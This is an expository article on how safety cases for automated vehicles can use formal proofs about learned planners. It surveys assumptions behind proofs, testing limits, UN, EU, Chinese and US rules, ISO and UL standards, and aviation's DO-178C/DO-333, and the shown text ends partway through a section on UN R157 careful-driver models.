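# What safety cases demand from formal guarantees about learned planners

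## Safety cases, learned planners and formal guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The practice dates from 1989, when British rules on major industrial hazards began to require safety cases from chemical sites, as Wagner and Carlan recount in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024). Makers of self-driving vehicles now write them too. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for such vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft requires manufacturers to submit a safety case, according to the summary in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

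In some of these vehicles the planner, the part that chooses the manoeuvre, is a neural network trained on data. Engineers cannot check such a network by reading it. One alternative is to prove mathematically that the behaviour of the network, or of the vehicle as a whole, stays within some bound. Such a proof can be strong evidence, but it covers only the specified property under the assumed conditions. Anyone who uses it in a safety case has to account for what it does not cover.

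An "acceptably safe" autonomous vehicle must have an acceptably low rate of losses, but that rate will not be zero, as Phil Koopman explains in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Koopman is the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles.

### A small safety case

A claim is what the developer asserts about the system. Evidence is what supports the claim, such as test results, analyses, inspection records and proofs. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. Developers split large claims into smaller ones until some evidence directly supports each one.

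*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) works through an example about pedestrians. It considers an automated driving system (ADS), hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, with components for sensing, planning and acting. The system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends it to work, consists of urban roads up to 70 km/h and highways up to 100 km/h. Based on Swedish accident data, the paper allows at most one pedestrian impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours of driving, and at most one above 40 km/h per billion hours. It assumes that a pedestrian gets in the way once per 1,000 hours on an urban road at 50 km/h, so at most one such encounter in a hundred may end in an impact below 10 km/h.

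Simplified a little, that target is the top claim of a safety case with two sub-claims. The first is that the design is safe, meaning that the car never hits the pedestrian as long as the sensors, planner, brakes and pedestrian all behave as a mathematical model describes. The evidence for it is a machine-checked proof. The second is that the real car's sensors, planner and brakes behave as the model describes in at least 99 encounters out of 100. The evidence for it is recorded sensor data, braking tests and records of the engineering process. The argument joining the two is that, if the design claim is true, an impact can happen only when something departs from the model, so impacts are at most as frequent as departures.

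Engineers usually draw such a case in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the current definition. Each claim is a rectangle, with the top claim at the head of the page. A parallelogram below it holds the argument step, and the rectangles for the two sub-claims are below that. Circles at the bottom refer to the evidence. Solid-headed arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it.

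An oval marked "A", attached by a line with a hollow arrowhead, holds an assumption. SCSC defines an assumption as an intentionally unsubstantiated statement. Krook and colleagues make one, that the pedestrian's sideways speed lies between zero and a fixed maximum. They offer no evidence for it and note that someone must check it against the roads where the car will drive.

The standard warns that drawing the diagram does not make the argument true. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that GSN gives little help in judging whether the evidence in the circles is good enough. The diagram is also only part of the safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes the argument from the full safety case, which also includes the documents the argument refers to.

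### What changes when the planner is learned

The traditional driving system is a pipeline. Perception finds the objects around the car, prediction forecasts where they will go, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) describes a planner that receives, in every cycle, the tracked objects with forecasts for the next six seconds, a map of the drivable area, the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate, and a command such as "left". The planner returns six points, half a second apart, for a controller to follow.

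*Look* gave the same perception to sixteen hand-written planners and to the learned planner of UniAD, a published driving model, in a photorealistic simulator. In one scenario, a car stands still 20 metres ahead. The learned planner hits it after four seconds, while the best hand-written planner passes it on the left using the same detections. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of those the best hand-written planner completed the route. A planner can therefore cause a crash even when its perception is good enough to avoid one. The result doesn't show that hand-written planners are safer in general, since seven of the sixteen scored below the learned one.

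For a safety case, the bigger difference is in what a reviewer can inspect. One of the hand-written planners calculates the arc the car would drive at each speed and turning rate it can reach, and discards every arc on which the car could no longer stop before an obstacle. A reviewer can find that rule in the code and check it against a requirement, whereas a trained network has no line of code that states such a rule.

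A learned planner chooses manoeuvres or actions, and its behaviour comes from training or numerical optimisation rather than hand-written rules. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) divides the training methods into imitation learning, in which the planner learns to copy expert drivers, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by interacting with an environment. Optimisation blurs the boundary between learned and hand-written planners. Look counts the best of the sixteen planners as a textbook method because engineers wrote the objective function it minimises. But engineers did not write the manoeuvre itself, which comes from a numerical solver that starts from several guesses because the problem has several local minima.

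Aviation engineers met this problem early because their software rules require them to trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. With machine learning, according to a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic." *Fifty Years* then treats neural networks as non-deterministic, which overstates the problem, since a trained network with fixed weights will normally return the same output for the same input. But engineers can't trace the requirement "brake for pedestrians" to any particular weight.

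There may not be a separate planner to examine. In the narrowest kind of end-to-end system, one network maps camera images directly to steering. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many current systems keep some structure between input and output, such as detected objects or occupied space, but train all of it towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a system in deployment. Training signals pass through the whole model, but it also outputs explicit objects and road elements, partly so that other software can check its trajectories while the car drives. These explicit outputs matter for proof because a statement about stopping distances has to refer to a distance, which raw pixels do not supply.

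### Three ways to get a guarantee

In the pedestrian example, the planner must brake as hard as it can whenever the situation stops being safe. This condition is simple to check for the hand-written controller that Krook and colleagues have in mind. If a network replaces that controller, its developer must justify the same claim another way. A formal guarantee is a mathematically proved statement that behaviour stays within a bound whenever the listed assumptions hold. There are three common ways to get one.

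Before deployment, engineers can treat the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and prove that its output stays in a permitted set for every input in some region, including inputs nobody has tested. In the pedestrian case, the region would contain every combination of speed and distance at which the car must brake, and the permitted set would contain only full braking.

Developers can also leave the network unproved and enforce the safety limit at run time. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the network proposes actions and an independent module filters out those that break a safety constraint. The proof then concerns the module and the vehicle. A filter without such a proof can still reduce collisions, though it may not eliminate them. In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) passed the output of two planners through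 one verification step, which cut at-fault collisions on a driving benchmark to 16, from 25 for each planner alone. Waymo's cars also have a checking layer, which the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes as a separate AI-based system that tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If part of the checker is learned, the developer has to support claims about that part too.

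The remaining option is a statistical bound, for instance that with 95% confidence the planner fails to brake in fewer than one encounter in a thousand. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues accept a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation as a guarantee, alongside outright proof, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A statistical bound comes from sampling encounters, not from analysing the network's interior, and it depends on future encounters resembling the sampled ones.

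### If A holds, P holds

All three have the form $A \Rightarrow P$, meaning that if assumptions A hold, property P holds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) credits formal verification with a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", so the guarantee holds only under those assumptions. In the pedestrian example, P is that no impact with a pedestrian ever occurs, and A has four parts.

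| Part of A | What it requires | Support that Krook and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Requests the hardest braking whenever the situation is not safe | Development under an existing automotive standard, with checks of outputs against inputs |
| Sensing | Within sensor range, the position error stays below a limit $\epsilon$, and a pedestrian ahead of the car never appears behind it | Recorded driving data |
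| Braking | Actual acceleration exceeds the requested value by at most $\delta$ | Tests with the vehicle responding |
| Road | The car does not reverse, and the pedestrian's sideways speed stays within fixed limits | None |

Krook and colleagues suppose that a proof of $A \Rightarrow P$ exists, since their aim is to show where it would sit in the case. Granting it, every violation of P must involve a failure of A, so

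$$\Pr(\text{not } P) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{not } A) \;\le\; p_{\text{planner}} + p_{\text{sensing}} + p_{\text{braking}} + p_{\text{road}},$$

where each $p$ is the probability, per encounter, that the part in question fails. The target of 0.01 becomes a budget to share among the parts. Their budget covers the planner, sensing and braking, and the oval in the diagram in effect sets $p_{\text{road}}$ to zero. If one pedestrian in fifty sprints faster than the model allows, the proof is still correct and the top claim has lost its support. This is why a reviewer asks about A. Wagner and Carlan put the general point as a distinction between a valid argument, whose premises would justify the conclusion, and a sound one, whose premises are also true. A proof can settle the validity of a step, but the truth of its premises needs evidence from the world.

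Developers have to explain in the safety case why the formula they chose for P captures the harm that matters. Suppose P is "no impact with a pedestrian", and a pedestrian walks into the side of a stationary car. If that counts as an impact, no planner can satisfy P, but if it does not, a planner can satisfy P while stopping the car across the pedestrian's path.

P also leaves some hazards out. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian and is hit from behind by a lorry still satisfies P, and so does a car that runs down a cyclist, if the model contains only pedestrians. The top claim in Wagner and Carlan's template is that the autonomous driver is safe enough to operate in its ODD. They publish nine levels of argument beneath that claim, covering the design, the organisation's safety culture and the handling of hazards found in service. A theorem about pedestrians supports one branch of that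 argument, and the remaining risk needs other evidence.

### How testing differs

Testing samples a system's behaviour. Engineers run the system on a road, on a track or in a simulator and record what happens. This requires no mathematical model of the network, works on networks too large to analyse, and can reveal hazards that nobody thought to include in a model.

Testing covers only some of the situations a planner could face. A planner may decide to pass a roadside pedestrian too fast to stop, but as Krook and colleagues note, that mistake shows only if the pedestrian steps out, perhaps several seconds later. The planner passes any test in which the pedestrian stays put, whereas a proof over the same model covers every moment at which the pedestrian could have moved.

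Test results also rest on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that drives a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene. It would be too generous to conclude that the vehicle probably fails less than once per million miles, because a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would still complete a million miles without failing about 37% of the time. The inference also fails if the surroundings change, as in their example of human drivers who grow more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

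Measured collision rates also depend on how the test represents the car's shape. On one set of recorded drives, Look found that a hand-written planner collided less often than UniAD's learned one (0.14% against 0.53%) when the test used the car's true outline. With a cruder box that does not turn with the car, the hand-written planner collided more often (0.75% against 0.28%), mostly because of two scenes in which the box was in the wrong place. Recorded drives are also limited because the other cars never react to the planner, which Waymo compares to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop simulation the other cars do react, which makes the test more like real traffic if the simulated drivers respond as real ones would.

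Testing can also check the assumptions that a proof relies on. Krook and colleagues would check the sensing assumption on recorded data by counting how often the position error exceeds the limit in the proof. That assumption concerns only the sensors, so the recordings remain usable after engineers rewrite the planner, whereas a crash rate measured on the complete car applies only to the version tested.

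## What standards and regulators ask for as evidence

None of the main rules for automated cars or aircraft software requires a formal proof, but in aviation a proof can replace particular tests. For automated cars, the manufacturer includes any proof in a safety case, and an assessor decides how much weight to give it. In the United States, no federal official has to read it before the car goes on sale.

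Below, a rule "credits" proof if it names proof as a way to meet a specific requirement, and "permits" proof if it lets manufacturers choose their own evidence, which may include a proof.

### The United Nations texts

The UN forum voted on 24 June 2026 for two texts that share a technical core. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) comes under a 1958 agreement among countries that mostly approve vehicle types before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. R185 binds the countries that apply it, while GTR 26 is a template that each country may turn into national law (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech, 2026).

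R185 is not in force yet. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

Both texts require the manufacturer to run an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks from development to retirement. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, show that its simulators and other test environments are credible, fit a data recorder, and report safety-relevant events once the cars are on the road. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail criteria. This comes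 from the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The driving requirements are stated in words, without numbers. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes one from the draft GTR: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A proof can establish an absolute statement like this if its assumptions hold, but no amount of testing can. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's trade body, objects that no driving system could comply, because sensors get blocked, other road users behave unpredictably, and cars take time and distance to stop. A proof can include stopping distance in its model, but its assumptions fail when sensors are blocked or road users behave unpredictably. As in the pedestrian example, the manufacturer would need separate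 evidence of how often that happens.

That evidence matters because the manufacturer also has to argue that the system as a whole is free from unreasonable risk. The Alliance complains that the draft GTR mixes this argument with the separate argument that the system complies with each listed requirement. A proof that the car never causes a collision in a model with cars and pedestrians strongly supports the compliance argument, but it gives much less support to the argument about overall risk, because that risk includes hazards outside the model.

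The validation rules list tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, but not proof. A manufacturer can include a proof in the safety case, where it chooses the arguments and the evidence. The rules for simulators are a good guide to what assessors will ask about a proof. An amendment to the GTR in June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. A proof also depends on a model of the car and the road, so an assessor can reasonably ask which speeds, road surfaces and manoeuvres that model covers, and who compared it with the real vehicle.

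### Who assesses the safety case under the UN texts

Under R185, the type-approval authority reviews the safety case, often through a technical service, a testing organisation it designates. Under the draft GTR, each country decides who reviews it. The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case and allows the authority to run its own confirmatory tests. These tests can reveal that an assumption in a proof is false. For example, if a proof assumes that the car brakes at no less than 6 m/s², and the authority measures 5 m/s² on a wet track within the operational design domain, the proof no longer covers that car on that surface.

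The UN's working party on automated vehicles has written a guidance document to go with the two regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the version submitted on 13 November 2026 covers what evidence to provide and how to structure a safety case, and the forum could adopt it in March 2027.

Both regulations require the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but neither defines that driver. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would let manufacturers explain how they apply this standard, using either a reference driver or a list of behaviours. A later version, also on GlobalAutoRegs, adds that no single approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine them. With a reference driver, the manufacturer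 compares its system with a model of how a good driver reacts, as UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping already does. With a list of behaviours, it shows that the system does what a good driver would do, such as keeping enough distance to stop. Either could be the subject of a theorem, but the manufacturer would have to defend its choice because neither approach is approved in advance.

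Some of R185's assessment rules are unfinished. In October 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A developer could prove that its planner meets a requirement and find no rule for how the authority should check compliance.

The UK and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also begun to consider whether a supplier could get approval for a driving system separately from any car. That would spare suppliers repeated assessments of the same software, but the UK paper warns that the requirements are hard to split and that companies might withhold information from each other. A proof would face both problems. In the pedestrian example, the planner's supplier can show that the planner requests full braking in time, but only the car maker can show how closely the brakes follow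 the request.

Neither regulation has a settled approach to learned components. Japan has proposed a programme of work on end-to-end systems. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system, a set of company procedures covering data, model development, verification and change control. The Netherlands says this would avoid both product-specific AI tests and a new approval for each model update. A proof about one network no longer applies after the developer retrains it, so under the Dutch proposal the company's own change procedure would have to require a new proof, without a regulator asking for it.

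### Europe and China

The European Union already had its own rules for fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how a national authority approves the driving system, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2026. Its recitals list the main parts: a safety management system, parameters for the traffic scenarios the system must handle, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results, and data the manufacturer must report from cars in use.

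The EU regulation comes closer than the UN texts to setting a number for acceptable risk. A footnote gives an indicative criterion of one death per ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the risk is reasonable compared with similar transport services. A proof alone cannot show that a system meets this criterion, because the figure includes deaths from every cause.

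In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that the EU regulation handles opaque software by testing the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how its components work. Under this approach, a manufacturer with a theorem about a planning network's output must also show how that output affects the vehicle's behaviour. Closed-loop verification needs less of this argument because it proves properties of the planner and vehicle acting together over time.

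Eriksson also concludes that European approval never resolves the uncertainty about these vehicles before sale, and that leaving much of it to on-road testing and surveillance afterwards makes the public the subjects of an extended experiment. That description is fair, because the regime depends heavily on in-use data. A proof could reduce the uncertainty that remains at approval, but only for what its model covers. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU is likely to bring R185 into its own approval system, so manufacturers may soon prepare the same safety case for R185 and EU approval.

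China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. It covers Level 3 systems, in which a person must be ready to take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which don't need anyone to take over within their operational design domain. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must bring the car to a state of minimal risk by itself, and it must be able to change lanes to do so.

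A requirement of that kind suits formal analysis, because the developer can try to prove that, from every state the car may reach in normal driving, some manoeuvre still leads to a safe stop. Nothing suggests that China requires such a proof. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft GTR and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A proof would therefore probably count in China, as under the GTR, as supporting evidence alongside the tests.

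### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates if something later goes wrong. The law requires these standards to be objective, which in practice means that different laboratories can repeat the test on a vehicle. None of the standards covers the safety of automated driving as a whole. According to *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026), self-certification concentrates the risk of inadequate evidence after the sale, in the reports that the regulator searches for problems, whereas type approval concentrates it before the sale, in tests and dossiers.

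GTR 26 doesn't change this by itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of a new GTR, and to notify the forum if it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly will not turn the text into regulation. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with proposed chapters on the safety case and on verification and validation with "advanced testing methodologies". The list of topics does not mention formal proof. Developers who think it deserves a defined place in the guidance can argue for it in the docket, which NHTSA opened on 31 July 2026 and plans to keep open for comments until July 2027.

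Before the UN vote, NHTSA had asked for comments on the draft GTR. Consumer Reports (2026), the non-profit product tester, and the Alliance both replied on 23 February, and both found the draft's "competent and careful human driver" baseline inadequate as it stood. Consumer Reports accepted the comparison in principle but wanted objective criteria that let manufacturers certify compliance and let NHTSA check it. The Alliance pointed out that the draft neither defines the baseline nor explains how to demonstrate equivalence, and preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk while research continues. It also argued that unless the draft states how many "reasonably foreseeable" scenarios are enough, manufacturers face an infinite space of tests.

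Proof partly addresses that complaint. If a theorem covers a whole range of pedestrian speeds, nobody has to decide how many speeds to test, but the theorem doesn't help decide which kinds of scenario belong on the list.

The main disagreement was over who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports warned that without meaningful independent evaluation, it would become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough for public roads. It asked NHTSA to evaluate safety cases itself, require independent experts, or find an equally strong alternative. The Alliance supported safety cases and adopting the GTR, but opposed review before deployment, which it called a type-approval mechanism that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to run. It proposed that NHTSA instead audit the documents and focus on problems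 after deployment.

The Alliance also stated that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases at the depth the GTR contemplates. The Alliance has an interest in that conclusion, but the concern is reasonable, particularly for mathematical evidence. An authority used to measuring headlamps and brakes may have nobody who can read a theorem about a neural network. Machine-checked proofs help because software verifies the logic, so the reviewer can concentrate on judging the property and the assumptions. That takes someone who knows how pedestrians and sensors behave and can tell what the formulas leave out.

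The Alliance asked for permission to use a company's own staff as independent reviewers, provided they had enough organisational separation. It also asked what qualifications reviewers need, and who is responsible if a reviewer approves a safety case for a system that turns out to be unsafe. The Alliance read the GTR draft as settling none of these points. An internal reviewer has easier access to the network and its training data, but works for the company that wants to sell the car.

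The industry also worries about litigation. The Alliance asked for protections that would keep internal safety analyses from being used as admissions in court. Formal proof adds to this worry because its list of assumptions is in effect the manufacturer's written statement of when the car might crash. A manufacturer that expects the list to be used in court has a reason to keep it short or vague, which would make it much less useful to a reviewer.

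Consumer Reports has asked for crash reports to record whether the system was outside its operational design domain, whether a relevant component failed, and how many miles the fleet drove. This is close to the information needed to tell whether a proof's assumptions held in a given crash. If they held and the proof had ruled out that collision, then the model or the proof would be wrong.

### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

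Much of the detail about evidence is in standards that manufacturers follow by choice, by contract, or because a regulator's guidance refers to them. For example, one proposed change to the UN guidance keeps the Chinese versions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 among its references for safety management.

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is the one most directly about safety cases. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, along with known pitfalls, and requires an assessment by someone independent of the development team. It does not set a pass mark for the vehicle's driving or prescribe a design, so a developer may use proof, and the assessor checks whether the argument around it deals with the listed topics. This makes UL 4600 a useful checklist for a developer with a strong theorem, who may be tempted to neglect hazards that the theorem does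 not cover.

Among road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 comes closest to recognizing formal proof as evidence. The standard, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers functional safety, meaning hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software errors. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. For each level, the standard lists verification methods and how strongly it recommends them. It recommends formal verification of software units at levels C and D, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. It highly recommends requirements-based testing at all four levels.

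Even at level D, a manufacturer can comply with ISO 26262 without any proof, and a manufacturer that has a proof must still test. The standard also requires a safety case, and the assessor must be more independent of the project at higher levels. The Alliance had this scheme in mind when it asked NHTSA to accept internal reviewers.

The software part of ISO 26262 suits code that engineers write from requirements. A hand-written monitor that limits a learned planner can follow the standard closely, and a proof about the monitor then counts as a recognised verification method. The planner itself fits less well. It might drive past a parked bus too fast because such buses were rare in its training data, even though no component has failed and the software runs as its developers built it.

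ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Engineers try to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios, then find enough of the unknown ones to argue that little risk remains. The standard leaves the choice of methods largely to the developer, so it permits proof. Proof can help with the known scenarios but not with the search for unknown ones.

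Two newer documents address automated driving and AI directly. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on achieving and demonstrating the safety of Level 3 and Level 4 systems through design, verification, validation and post-deployment activity, according to the scope statement in BSI's *Road vehicles*. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It covers requirements for data, training and verification. It also calls for an assurance argument about the AI component, in effect a small safety case within the vehicle's safety case, where a proof about a planning network would naturally go.

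Both documents have a lower status than a full ISO standard, and neither requires proof for compliance. IEEE 2846, a standard on which assumptions about other road users a safety model may include, is also relevant to the assumptions inside a proof.

### Aviation's objectives

Aircraft software has a stricter and more detailed system. RTCA, an American standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the same text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it as one way to show compliance with their rules. It assigns each piece of software a level according to the worst effect its failure could have. Level A, where a failure could lead to the loss of the aircraft, has 71 objectives, and Level D has 26. One objective is that the source code complies with its detailed requirements,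 and another is that the tests cover the structure of the code. The developer produces evidence for each objective, and the authority reviews it.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement published alongside DO-178C, explains how a formal analysis can meet objectives that a developer would otherwise meet by review or testing. Before its publication, Airbus had already replaced unit tests with proofs for some of the A380's software.

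Take a small monitor for a drone as an illustration. It must hand control to a fallback whenever the drone might be unable to stop before a boundary. With speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and guaranteed braking $b$, the condition for handing over is that the distance $d$ to the boundary satisfies

$$d \le vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², the drone travels 10 metres before braking and 40 while stopping, so the monitor must act at 50 metres. A tester would try distances just above and below 50 metres, then do the same at other speeds. At Level A, the tester must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the monitor also hands over when it loses its position signal, the tests must include a case in which only the lost signal triggers the handover.

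A proof can show instead that the code hands over in time for every speed and distance within declared ranges, even when rounding in the computer's arithmetic shifts the result slightly. DO-333 requires the notation to have a precise mathematical meaning and the method to be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. The developer must also state and justify every assumption, including the braking figure of 5 m/s² in this example. If the analysis is of the source code, the developer needs further evidence that the property still holds in the compiled program.

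DO-333 still requires tests on the target computer, because the proof concerns a mathematical model of the program and the hardware may not match it. Measuring code coverage helps to find code that no requirement explains, which a proof of the listed requirements could miss. DO-333 therefore requires developers who omit this measurement to provide other evidence that the analysis covers every requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that there are no unintended data flows or unexplained code.

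Learned planners have difficulty meeting the condition about complete requirements. Developers usually train a planner because they cannot write down everything it should do. They can prove that a network never commands a turn beyond some limit, which may be valuable, but a handful of such limits does not fully describe its function. Code coverage does not help much, because a neural network runs almost the same instructions for every input. A few tests can execute all of its code and reveal very little about its behaviour.

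Aviation authorities and standards bodies are working on rules for learned components. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment on the trustworthiness of AI, which adds objectives for the data, the training process and the trained model. It concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning, so a planner trained by reinforcement learning falls outside its main scope. EASA's earlier concept paper treats formal methods as a possible means of meeting some of the objectives, such as robustness to small changes in the input, and EASA has studied that use with Collins Aerospace. This gives an applicant grounds to propose a proof, but it is weaker than the credit in DO-333, which specifies in advance which evidence a proof can replace.

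SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft when EASA issued its proposal. Even after publication, an applicant could get certification credit for following it only if an authority recognised it. An applicant who wants to rely on the standard should therefore agree with the authority on the version and scope before starting the proofs.

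### Why aviation can credit a proof one objective at a time

In aviation, by contrast, engineers do a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft before anyone applies DO-178C. They identify the dangerous failures, write requirements to prevent them and set the level of each piece of software. DO-178C then covers the narrower question of whether the software correctly implements its requirements, which a proof is well suited to settle. The authority can accept a proof for one objective without reconsidering whether the whole aircraft is safe, because other engineers have already made that argument under other rules.

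In aviation, the proof also does not have to yield a number. Aviation rules set probability targets for hardware failures, but DO-178C assigns software a degree of rigour rather than a failure rate, and evidence either meets an objective or does not. In the pedestrian example, by contrast, the planner was allowed a share of the one failed encounter permitted in every hundred. A road vehicle manufacturer that makes a claim about risk has to explain how its theorem changes that risk.

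Road regulators cannot easily copy aviation's split, since nobody has a complete list of requirements for driving in a city. The UN texts leave the manufacturer to define safe driving in its operational design domain, and the assessor has to judge both that definition and the evidence for it. If the manufacturer proves that its car always keeps a safe gap, the assessor will want to know whether the gap is the right one, what happens when another car cuts in, and which crashes have nothing to do with gaps. Crediting the proof for a single objective would settle whether the car keeps the gap, which was already the clearest part, but leave these other questions open.

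Under aviation's system, software can meet every objective and still implement a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software pushed the nose down much as its designers had specified. The main fault was a design that let a single faulty sensor trigger this response. A proof that the code met its specification would have succeeded without preventing either crash. Road rules at least have the same assessor review both the choice of requirement and the proof, although that assessor has less guidance on how to judge either.

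A road-vehicle manufacturer can still follow aviation by writing the safety case so that one branch ends in a narrow claim about a monitor or a braking rule, with the proof as evidence for that claim alone. The assessor can then accept or reject the proof on its own, and judge the choice of rule and its assumptions in other branches.

The position in December 2026 is as follows.

| Rule | Main evidence | Who judges it | Formal proof |
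|---|---|---|---|
| UN R185 (due in force January 2027) | Safety case, safety management, tests, in-service reports | Type-approval authority, before sale | Permitted |
| GTR 26 | As for R185 | Each country decides | Permitted |
| EU 2022/1426 | Safety concept, safety management, scenario tests, in-use data | Type-approval authority, before sale | Permitted |
| GB 44721:2026 (from July 2027) | National requirements that build on the draft GTR | Chinese authorities | Probably permitted |
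| US federal rules | Self-certification, crash reports | Manufacturer first, NHTSA afterwards | Unmentioned |
| UL 4600 | Safety case covering listed topics | Independent assessor | Permitted |
| ISO 26262 | Safety case, verification methods chosen by ASIL | Assessor with independence set by ASIL | Recommended at ASIL C and D |
| ISO 21448, ISO/TS 5083, ISO/PAS 8800 | Scenario analysis, validation, argument about AI components | Manufacturer and its assessors | Permitted |
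| DO-178C with DO-333 | Evidence for up to 71 objectives | FAA or EASA | Credited in place of some tests |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Evidence on data, training and the trained model | EASA | A possible means for some objectives |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development process for machine learning | Authorities that recognise it | No credit before recognition |

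## Turning "safe enough" into a property that can be proved

R185's overall requirements are freedom from unreasonable risk and driving at least as well as a competent and careful human. Neither is precise enough to prove. In ISO 26262, risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". Koopman and Widen (2024) quote this definition in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* and find it too narrow. A proof needs a statement about quantities such as positions, speeds and times. Engineers therefore prove a substitute requirement, and the safety case has to explain what the substitute leaves out.

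### Replacing the careful driver with a model

UN Regulation No. 157 contains two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. If a modelled driver would avoid a crash, the crash counts as preventable and the automated car should avoid it too.

In the first model, the driver notices a car in the next lane once it strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to reach the brake. If a collision is then less than two seconds away, the driver brakes, reaching a deceleration of 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds. Since the model is arithmetic, a developer could try to prove that its planner avoids every crash that the modelled driver avoids.

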